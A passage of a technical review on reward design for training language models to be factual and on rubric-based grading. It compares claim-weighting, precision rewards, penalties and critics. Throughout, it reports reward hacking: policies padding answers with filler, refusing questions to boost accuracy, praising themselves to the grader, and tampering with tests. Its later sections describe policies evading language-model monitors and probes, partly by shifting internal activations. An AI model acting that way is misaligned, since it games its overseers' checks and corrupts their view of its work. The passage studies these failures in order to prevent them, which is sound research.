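Deletion alone accounts for most of the improvement. Judging from the totals, the full system made only about 260 claims vaguer and deleted about 620. Goren and colleagues found a larger benefit from vaguer wording. They had five models rate their own confidence in each claim, then compared deleting doubtful claims with making them vaguer. When both methods kept the same amount of information, vaguer wording had a lower error rate than deletion, by an average of about 21% on biographies and 13% on general questions. The studies' results may differ because 92% of the claims in the GPT-5.4 study's drafts already had support, which left less to repair.

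A small change in wording can sometimes make an overly specific claim true. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so almost two decades earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake. Goren and colleagues point out that "has taken pictures" would have been correct. They also criticise earlier work, including the Meena study, for treating specificity as good in itself, without considering whether the speaker knew enough to be specific.

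Instructions to verifiers often guard against only one of the two failures, unsupported detail or vagueness. Under a judging principle in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), unsupported specifics count as hallucinations, and the short answer "cocoa beans" beats a long essay on chocolate that also lists coconut oil as a main ingredient. In the grading examples in *Features as Rewards* (2026), a correction fails if it replaces a specific year with a whole century. A verifier for R needs both instructions, or the policy will drift towards whichever failure is not penalized.

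Comparing details with the source can also stop invented ones from raising the specificity score. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) counts an image description as specific if it matches its own image better than other images. When GPT-4o-mini made one detail false in each of 37 accurate descriptions, the correct image's average rank fell from about 17th to 31st, so the false details lowered the score. A verifier that reads only the answer has no source to compare it with, so an invented detail looks as specific as a real one.

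### Core and the problem of obvious claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *CORE* two ways a model can inflate the supported share of its claims. It can state things that are obviously true, or repeat one safe fact in different words. For example, a biography consisting only of ten versions of "Biden is a human" would get a perfect score.

Their remedy, Core, works between the step that splits an answer into claims and the step that checks them. It begins with a list of "bleached" claims that hold for nearly any subject of the same kind, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" or "X is famous". For each claim in the answer, a small model estimates how probable the claim is, given a bleached one. The claim's weight is

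weight = −log(probability of the claim, given the bleached claim that makes it most likely)

A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. In practice, Core drops any claim that follows from a bleached one.

A program then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Five paraphrases of one fact therefore count once. The verifier checks only the selected claims, and the score is the share that are supported. The selection also prevents an answer from earning credit on an unknown fact by stating every alternative. An answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails would normally get 50%, because one of the two must be right. Core selects the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false, so the answer scores 0.

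To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write bad biographies on purpose. One was Mistral-7B and the other was GPT-2, which is much older and smaller. They scored the results with FActScore, with and without Core:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
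| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's output scored 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral biography, even though it contained almost no information. Repetition didn't help GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, the researchers made some claims in good biographies false and then added empty sentences. With enough of these, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

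However, Core probably discards some useful claims too. On medical questions, with the search-based metric SAFE as the base metric, it lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The test texts also had exactly the two flaws that Core checks for, and no people rated the results. Core also doesn't penalize answers for being short, since an answer with one informative, supported claim still scores 100%.

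Core can also reward off-topic claims, because its basic weight measures how surprising a claim is, and a fact about a different subject can be very surprising. Jiang and colleagues offer a version that multiplies the weight by a yes-or-no judgement of relevance. Later training experiments suggest this addition is important.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward meant to close off both short answers and irrelevant ones. A model can easily produce one correct fact, but it will struggle to produce 50 without an error, even though both answers would have perfect precision, the share of claims with support. The reward is

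reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ W

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

The table gives the reward for three answers, using natural logarithms and excluding any credit for a win. With μ = 0.1, as in the experiments, a win adds 0.1.

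| Supported claims | F / (T + 1) | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.882 | 0.921 | 1.265 |
| 50 of 50 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.374 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also gives an answer with no claims a score of 0, which solves the problem of vacuous groundedness, and halves the score of a single safe claim. An answer with 1 of 1 claims supported would beat one with 45 of 50 on plain precision, but it scores much lower here, even with λ at 0. A win is worth about as much as avoiding five errors in 50 claims. With λ at 0, an answer with 45 of 50 and a win scores 0.982, just above an answer with 50 of 50 and no win.

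Relevance was added to the reward because of answers like one from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that "specific details about his work are not readily available". It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it hardly mentioned Wildes again.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

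| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
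| All three, heavy weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, yet GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both the precision and detail terms.

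Rewarding relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was less than two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. The heaviest weight on detail produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but the win rate fell back to 45.7%, a problem that neither precision nor the number of supported claims would have revealed.

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision shortens answers, but in the ablation the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under precision alone. This may be because the 1 in the denominator already favours longer answers. The win rates come from one language model, and no people checked the results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to cost. They used different models as judges in training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the training judge's preferences.

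### Evasive brevity

A stricter factuality rule rewards brevity much more. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if the verifier found support for every claim and 0 if any claim failed. They subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for low information density. An answer that addressed the question and added nothing else received the full density penalty.

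Under this rule, each extra claim makes an answer more likely to fail. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of passing and the claims are independent. An answer with 20 claims then passes about 36% of the time, and one with five claims passes about 77% of the time. Cutting 15 claims therefore gains about 0.41 points on average and loses at most 0.2 for lower density, so the density penalty is too small to discourage the cuts.

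The policies learned to be brief. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the share of correct claims multiplied by the number of claims.

| Test | Answers with no wrong claim | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
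| LongFact (general questions) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On biographies, the shorter answers were better. The untrained model had made up most of its claims, and after training the average answer contained more correct claims and far fewer wrong ones. On questions about a supplied document, training removed almost half the correct information. The untrained model was already right about 84% of the time on these questions, so most of what training removed was true. Making fewer claims can therefore improve answers or make them worse, depending on which claims the model drops.

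The first column also makes the trained model look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct. The trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals could account for most of the 44.2%.

The researchers also tried two other ways of getting longer answers. The first rewarded an answer when a judge found it more informative than the untrained model's. This barely increased the number of claims, and the researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring short, accurate answers because the long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This produced more claims, but accuracy was the lowest of any version on all three tests. The second reward counted every claim, whereas F in Chen and colleagues' formula counts only supported ones, which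 probably explains why adding detail reduced accuracy so much more here.

### Filler in an independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be factual, including Chen and colleagues' reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they applied all five methods to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results in the same way, no method substantially improved on the original model.

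Several apparent gains came from models saying less. After FAITH trained the model on short quiz answers, its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Its precision on biographies was the highest of any method, at 37%, but it made only 0.4 supported claims per answer. With KnowRL, the share of 500 factual questions the model refused rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure leaves out refusals.

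Chen and colleagues' reward had the opposite weakness, because it gave true claims the same credit even when they were about the wrong subject. Amatya and colleagues call these off-subject claims filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and named some famous ones. The factuality term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

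These answers come from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run included it, but the reward still rose with the number of filler claims. A win adds only 0.1, so a policy can earn most of the reward without mentioning the subject. The same weight was enough to restore the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the two results may be compatible. Training compares answers to the same prompt, and if those answers differ in precision by only a few hundredths, a bonus of 0.1 decides which one scores highest. The bonus has no effect when every answer in the group is off topic.

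The study shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but it is weaker evidence that training produces filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by about 7 points for the untrained model and 4 points for the model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward. On general instructions, the drops were about 13 and 15 points. Most of the filler was therefore present before training. The run also had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it can't settle whether the full method works.

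The usual scoring of claims also still had the faults that Core was built to correct. The VeriScore verifier counted "was a community leader" twice for the same woman because the wording differed slightly, and it accepted bare song titles as claims.

A scorer can filter out irrelevant claims first or, more strictly, credit only the sentences that the question needs. But relevance is a judgement, and the filter made many mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If it were part of a reward, the filter would often penalize the details that a specificity criterion should encourage. The same risk applies to S, since a verifier has to decide whether each detail is relevant to the question before it can count the claim as specific.

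## The reversed adversarial penalty: scoring what an answer should not do

The third term of R, 1 − A, rewards an answer for avoiding faults, while groundedness and specificity reward it for what it contains. Avoiding faults is harder to define and score because no list of possible faults is complete, and because an answer that says nothing has none of them.

### What counts as adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least three things. One is content that misleads or harms the reader, such as dangerous medical advice. Another is text aimed at the grader, such as praise for the answer or a claim that it follows every instruction. This text may not harm the reader. The third is a second model that acts as a critic and searches an answer for its worst flaw, even if that flaw is unintentional.

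The same answer can get different verdicts under these meanings. In the blood-pressure trial, 61 of the 240 patients who took the drug dropped out before week 12. Each row below contains a possible answer to a question about the drug.

| Answer | Does it mislead or harm the reader? | Does it address the grader? | Would a fact-checking critic find an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "62 of the 240 patients dropped out" | Hardly | No | Yes |
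| "61 of the 240 patients dropped out", plus a sentence declaring the answer complete and accurate | No | Yes | No |
| "Double the dose if you feel dizzy" | Yes | No | No, because this is advice and not a factual claim |

The second answer has G = 1 and S = 1 if its closing sentence isn't counted as a claim. R is then 0.667 if A covers self-praise and 1 if it doesn't. If a rubric doesn't define "adversarial content", the verifier has to decide whether self-praise counts.

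In R, A covers misleading text and text aimed at the grader, while G covers honest mistakes. A rubric writer might want A to cover wrong details too. For an answer with one exact claim, that change discourages guessing as much as counting only supported claims towards S does.

### Credit for avoidance or subtraction

A penalty can enter the total in two ways. Let P be the total weight of the properties an answer should have and N the total weight of the faults it should avoid. Let p be the weight of the good properties it has and n the weight of the faults it commits. One convention gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by all the weights:

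score = (p + N − n) / (P + N)

The other subtracts each fault committed, divides by the positive weights only, and raises any negative result to zero, which is called clipping:

score = max(0, (p − n) / P)

When the three criteria have equal weights, the first formula is R and the second is max(0, (G + S − A) / 2). The table applies both formulas to four answers.

| Answer | G | S | A | Credit for avoidance (R) | Subtraction, before clipping | Subtraction, after clipping |
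|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Careful, but full of self-praise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Poor and somewhat misleading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor and thoroughly misleading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.133 | −0.30 | 0 |

Before clipping, the two conventions always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order. P and N are fixed for that prompt, so both scores depend only on p − n and rise with it. The conventions also have the same effect in GRPO, because standardising the scores within a group removes any difference in starting point or scale.

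With clipping, the last two answers both score zero, although one is much more misleading than the other. Once an answer's faults cancel out its merits, further violations don't lower its score. If every answer in a GRPO group scores zero, that prompt provides no learning signal, even if some answers were far worse than others. A developer can clip scores to between 0 and 1 for reporting and still train on the unclipped ones.

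Giving credit for avoided faults makes scores harder to compare across prompts, because a rubric that lists many faults gives a high starting score to any answer that commits none. If a rubric has two wanted properties and eight faults, all weighted equally, an answer with none of the properties and none of the faults scores 0.8. If the rubric has eight wanted properties and two faults, the same answer scores 0.2. An average over many prompts therefore depends partly on how many faults the rubric writers happened to list.

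### What an empty answer earns

A blank answer has S = 0 and A = 0, so, like any harmless reply without claims, it scores 0.667 if the verifier counts it as fully grounded. Half of this score comes from the default value of G. The other half, a third of the available marks, comes from avoiding a penalty that the answer could not have triggered. An honest attempt with half its claims supported and S = 0.4 scores only 0.633, so a policy whose attempts average no more than this would score higher by leaving the answer blank.

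Setting G to 0 instead leaves a score of 0.333, all from the unused penalty. This amount cancels in GRPO when the other answers in the group also incur no penalty, but it distorts reported results because a model that returned nothing would still average 0.333.

With G set to 0, subtraction gives a blank answer a score of zero, which seems more sensible. But clipping raises negative scores to zero, so an answer whose faults outweigh its merits ties with the blank one, and training doesn't favor a blank answer over a misleading one. The blank answer ranks higher if the rubric gives credit for avoidance or subtracts without clipping.

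A criterion can sound like a penalty and still require the answer to include something. In the medical rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print, the item labelled "Pitfall" checks that the answer does not omit the danger of overcorrection, so a blank answer fails it. The prompt they used to generate rubrics defines pitfalls as "Common mistakes or omissions", so a blank answer passes only the pitfall items that concern mistakes. Counting how many of a rubric's points an empty answer can earn therefore requires reading the content of each item rather than relying on its label.

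### Reading "met" the wrong way round

Verifiers usually return a single word or digit for each criterion, and its meaning is easy to reverse when the criterion concerns a fault. If the criterion is "The answer praises itself", then "met" means that the fault is present and the answer should lose credit. A verifier that treats "met" as a general sign of approval will get this backwards. Rewording the criterion as "The answer avoids praising itself" makes "met" mean that the fault is absent.

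Suppose two answers both have G and S of 0.8, but one is clean and the other is full of self-praise. They should score 0.867 and 0.533 respectively. If the verifier reverses every verdict on A, the scores swap and training teaches the model to praise its own answers. If it reverses only a random share e of those verdicts, the average gap between the two scores shrinks to 1 − 2e of its correct size, so the penalty is a fifth weaker at 10% and disappears at 50%.

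Explicit instructions can reduce these errors. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, a study of how to weight criteria, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tell the verifier to mark a criterion that forbids something as satisfied "only when the prohibited condition is absent". The verifier must also give a short reason that agrees with its verdict, which makes a reversed verdict easier to spot. A separate prompt, which asks a model how important each criterion is, tells it to judge the value of avoiding the defect and not to reverse the criterion's meaning. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of these instructions on their own.

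Another option is to name the output after the fault. The detector in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) returns a field called "has_self_evaluation", which is true when the answer praises itself, along with a copy of the offending text. The name makes the field's meaning fairly clear, but the examples in the same prompt mark self-praise as "[PASS]", meaning that the text matches the pattern. A model or programmer who took "pass" to mean that the answer was acceptable would reverse the penalty.

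The program also has to reverse the score exactly once. If the verifier already gives a high score A when a fault is absent, computing 1 − A penalizes answers without the fault. One test is to score an answer with an obvious fault, remove the fault, and check that the total rises.

### Naming a fault before penalising it

A verifier can deduct marks only for faults that its instructions describe. Specific descriptions miss faults that nobody anticipated, but general terms such as "unwanted content" leave unclear what should be penalized. In two projects, developers wrote their penalties after seeing a policy exploit the reward.

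Huang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with more than 10,000 rubrics, many for creative or emotionally sensitive writing. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit some criteria without improving. They collected outputs with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types and wrote a defence rubric, which they applied in all later stages of training.

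The published version of this rubric checks whether an answer contains praise for the user's question in its opening sentence or praise for the answer itself anywhere in the text. Both definitions are narrow. Calling artificial intelligence an interesting field does not count as praise for the question, and calling physics an objective science does not count as praise for the answer. An answer with either kind of praise scores zero, whatever its other merits.

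Even narrow definitions can penalize acceptable answers. If someone asks whether a survey question is well written, a reply that opens by calling it a good question answers the request but would score zero because it fits the rule.

Huang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the defence rubric made training more stable and let them train for longer by reducing the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs. The finished model scored 5.2 points higher than the original on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but that gain reflects the whole training method and can't be credited to the defence rubric.

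He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, met a similar problem at Meta when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the policy claimed in its answers that it had followed every instruction, and the verifier gave those answers undeserved credit. They added two criteria to every rubric. One is whether the response is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other is whether it is complete, with no cut-off final sentence. "Yes" is the good answer to both, as it is for the rest of the rubric, so no score has to be reversed.

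The researchers write that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. When they removed the criteria, the policy tended to produce self-evaluation or overlong answers again. They do not report how often this happened with and without the criteria.

They also trained the verifier on human verdicts, which makes it harder to tell how much the new criteria achieved. The training raised the verifier's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. These are F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections. They cover every kind of criterion, so they don't measure how well the verifier detects self-praise in particular.

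He and colleagues made the penalty severe by giving an answer a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one sentence of self-praise could reduce the reward to 0. After training with this reward, the model fully satisfied 58.1% of the rubrics in their benchmark, up from 51.4%. Rewarding the share of criteria met instead gave 53.6%. This comparison favours the strict reward, because the benchmark also requires an answer to meet every criterion. Rewarding the share of criteria met did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4% against 56.4% for the strict reward. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%.

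In R, by contrast, a flagged fault removes at most a third of the marks, which may be too little to deter a trick that works. Suppose an honest answer has G = 0.4 and S = 0.5, so it scores 0.633. Flattering the verifier raises G and S to 0.8 each, and the adversarial criterion catches this 60% of the time. The flattering answer scores 0.867 when it goes unnoticed and 0.533 when it is caught, for an average of 0.667, which is higher than the honest score. In general, a trick that sets A to 1 when caught raises the average score whenever the total rise in G and S exceeds the probability of being caught. If detection reduced the whole score to zero, the same trick would average only 0.347. But a false alarm would then remove all of an honest answer's 0.633, whereas R would remove 0.333.

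### A blind second check on high scores

Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy finds them. In *PReMISE*, an Amazon framework for testing and repairing rubrics, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it might give a high mark to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period for electronics when the shop allows 30 days.

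Their test uses three models. An attacker reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. If the score is high, a third model decides whether the answer is genuine or an exploit, without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all attempts that score highly and that the third model labels as exploits.

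When a criterion is too easy to fool, another model proposes changes to its wording. It can add a clause saying what not to reward, cap the score when something essential is missing, or replace an abstract quality with something observable. Each revised criterion is limited to 150 words and two clauses against gaming. Roy and colleagues accept a revision only if it lowers the fool rate on separate examples without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

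These repairs lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, so more than a third of the attacks still worked. Agreement between judges hardly changed, falling from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge that marked every answer more harshly would also have a lower fool rate, so the figure is informative only alongside a measure of how the revised rubric scores good answers.

Agreement between judges is a poor measure of how easily a rubric can be fooled, because several judges can agree on a score by all making the same mistake. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics. AgentEval's rubrics had the highest agreement, at 0.58, but Auto-Rubric's were fooled least often, at a rate of 30%.

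Telling the verifier not to reward something is weaker than penalizing it. If a rubric tells the verifier to ignore self-praise, the praise doesn't change the score, so a policy can keep producing it and gain whenever the verifier rewards it by mistake. With a penalty, each failed attempt lowers the score. The blind check could supply such a penalty by setting A only for high-scoring answers. That would take less work than checking every answer, and training would reinforce errors in high-scoring answers the most.

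### A critic that looks for the worst flaw

Fixed penalties need a list of faults written in advance. *RLAC* (2025) describes training a critic to name a likely fault in each answer instead. When the policy writes a biography, the critic picks one claim it predicts is wrong, and an external checker verifies it. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If the claim is right, the rewards are reversed. The critic isn't rewarded for inventing faults, because the checker has to confirm them.

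The method treats an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement. If each requirement is scored 1 or 0, the product of the scores is 1 only when every requirement is met, so it equals the lowest score. A critic that always found the worst flaw would therefore make other checks unnecessary.

Real critics miss errors, so the reward depends heavily on how good the critic is. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, one of them false. Its supported share is 95%, but under this method the biography earns 0 if the critic picks the false claim and 1 if the critic picks any other. A critic choosing at random would catch the error only 5% of the time, so the critic needs training too, and it has to find the mistakes that remain as the policy improves.

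The researchers trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others, using FActScore as the checker. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when asked for eight sentences.

| Method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 65.3% | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 72.3% | – |
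| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 24.33 | 3.03 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's main benefit was that it needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that verified every fact. The share of correct facts was only 2.2 percentage points higher, and the biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The advantage was larger with the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 81.7% against 77.5%. FActScore also graded the final biographies, so part of the improvement could come from learning what FActScore tends to accept.

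A critic is better suited to programs, because nobody can list every input that might break one. The critic proposes a test case that it expects the program to fail. *RLAC* reports average scores of 53.2 and 56.6 for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. These scores are higher than those of the earlier methods in its comparison, and the models used 9% of those methods' training data.

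A critic removes the need to list faults in advance, but it can prove only the faults that its checker can test for. FActScore would confirm that a dropout figure was wrong, but not that an answer flattered the grader. A developer who used the critic's verdict as A would still need a separate criterion for self-praise.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

When a verifier flags an answer during training, the developer can drop it from the update, so the policy learns nothing from it, or lower its reward, which can teach the policy to avoid the fault.

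Whether the penalty discourages an answer depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose a policy produces an answer that flatters the verifier and gets G = 0.9 and S = 0.9. It would score 0.933 without a penalty, but with A = 1 it scores 0.600. If the other three answers score 0.867, 0.500 and 0.433, the group's average is also 0.600, so GRPO makes the flattering answer neither more nor less likely, just as if it had been discarded. If the other answers scored lower, the flattering answer would be above average and training would reinforce it despite the penalty.

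Early experiments with Qwen3-4B compared the two approaches on programming problems, where the policy could cheat by interfering with the tests. Penalties suppressed cheating better than discarding did, especially when detection was imperfect. But they did more damage to the policy's programming when the detector flagged honest solutions, because they punished solutions that discarding would have ignored. When discarding removed many answers, the few cheats that the detector missed made up a larger share of the remaining answers and had more influence on training. These results came from only a few runs of each version, and outcomes varied widely between runs.

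In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results from penalties. They ran each version ten times and penalised cheating using one of two monitors, a language model that read the answers or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). In most runs the policy still learned to cheat, and the policies ended up much worse at programming than one trained without the loophole.

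For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a kind of mistake that a monitor keeps making, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

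Expected rewards explain part of this. A correct solution earned 3.5 points and code that merely compiled earned 0.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, they earned about 1.25 points on average, while cheating earned 0.8. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 0.65 for honest attempts and 1.4 for cheating. A monitor that is accurate enough before training can therefore become inadequate if the policy learns to evade it, lowering its accuracy until cheating earns more.

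The language model was vulnerable to text that made cheating look legitimate. In runs without a monitor, 5% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs where the language model imposed the penalty. The penalty had encouraged text directed at the grader, which an adversarial criterion is supposed to discourage. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so explanations alone can't account for its failure.

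Probes failed in a different way. The policy first began to cheat in a way that the probe had always been poor at recognising. Its internal activations then shifted so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. Probes trained on examples of this form of cheating did suppress it. When the researchers changed the order of the training data, cheating did not take hold, but the policy's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

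One of the other tasks in the study resembles R more closely. The policy wrote biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, the share that were true and a language model's rating of quality. It learned to add many facts at the expense of truth, so the separate reward for correctness didn't stop it from inventing them. In some versions of this task and of a medical one, better-designed monitors brought the rate of such behaviour back to its level before training. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor has to intervene often enough to suppress cheating, but that frequent or heavy penalties can dominate the reward and encourage the policy to evade the monitor.

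## How well rubric scores agree with human judgement

Before training a policy on a rubric, a developer can test the rubric on a fixed set of answers that people have also judged. The test should check whether the verifier applies each criterion as a person would and whether the total scores rank the answers in the same order. A rubric that rewards the wrong things can produce a poor ranking even when the verdicts are correct, while wrong verdicts can leave the ranking intact if they affect every answer equally.

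### Measuring agreement on one criterion

The simplest measure, raw agreement, can mislead. Suppose people check answers against 100 criteria and judge 80 to be met. A verifier that marks every criterion as met agrees with them 80% of the time. A verifier that gets 64 of the 80 met criteria and 16 of the 20 unmet ones right also scores 80%, even though the first verifier never detects an unmet criterion.

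| Measure | Marks everything as met | Checks each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (unmet criteria marked as met) | 100% | 20% |
| False-negative rate (met criteria marked as unmet) | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the verifier's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because it is less sensitive than raw agreement to imbalance between the two labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

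The direction of the errors matters too, because a policy can exploit false positives. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), adding four worked examples to a judge's prompt made it pass fluent records of an agent's work too readily. It wrongly passed 17 of 62 test cases, and its kappa was slightly below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that one weak verifier had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific rubrics. The verifier was compared with a panel of stronger models, so these rates don't measure agreement with people.

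### Physicians and verifiers on HealthBench

HealthBench is a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Its scoring method subtracts points for errors and risks, then divides the total by the positive points available. It clips only a model's average over all conversations, not the score for each one, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. The benchmark includes 29,511 cases, each labelled by two to five physicians, for testing verifiers on these consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original verifier. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, and 0.672 for physicians scored against one another.

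Verifiers agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* puts their disagreement rate at about 22.5%. If physicians err independently and equally often, that rate implies each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would match any one physician only about 87% of the time. Clearer rubric wording would probably not help much, since differences in rubric design explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

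Resolving disagreements between human graders gives a better standard for testing automatic verifiers. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had pairs of physicians grade the same answers. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. The researchers then resolved the differences to produce a single set of labels. The original HealthBench test compares a verifier with each physician separately, so some of the verifier's apparent error may be noise in the physicians' labels.

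Verifiers that match physicians about equally well can still disagree with each other. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for single conversations but stricter on consensus criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to compare pairs of answers in an experiment where one model wrote answers and another inserted errors. GPT-4.1 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the result was a win, tie or loss for only 56.7% of pairs, and with GLM 5.2 for 51.2%, with kappas of about 0.2. Agreement may have been so low because one changed verdict can reverse the result when the two answers differ only slightly.

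### RuVerBench and long outputs

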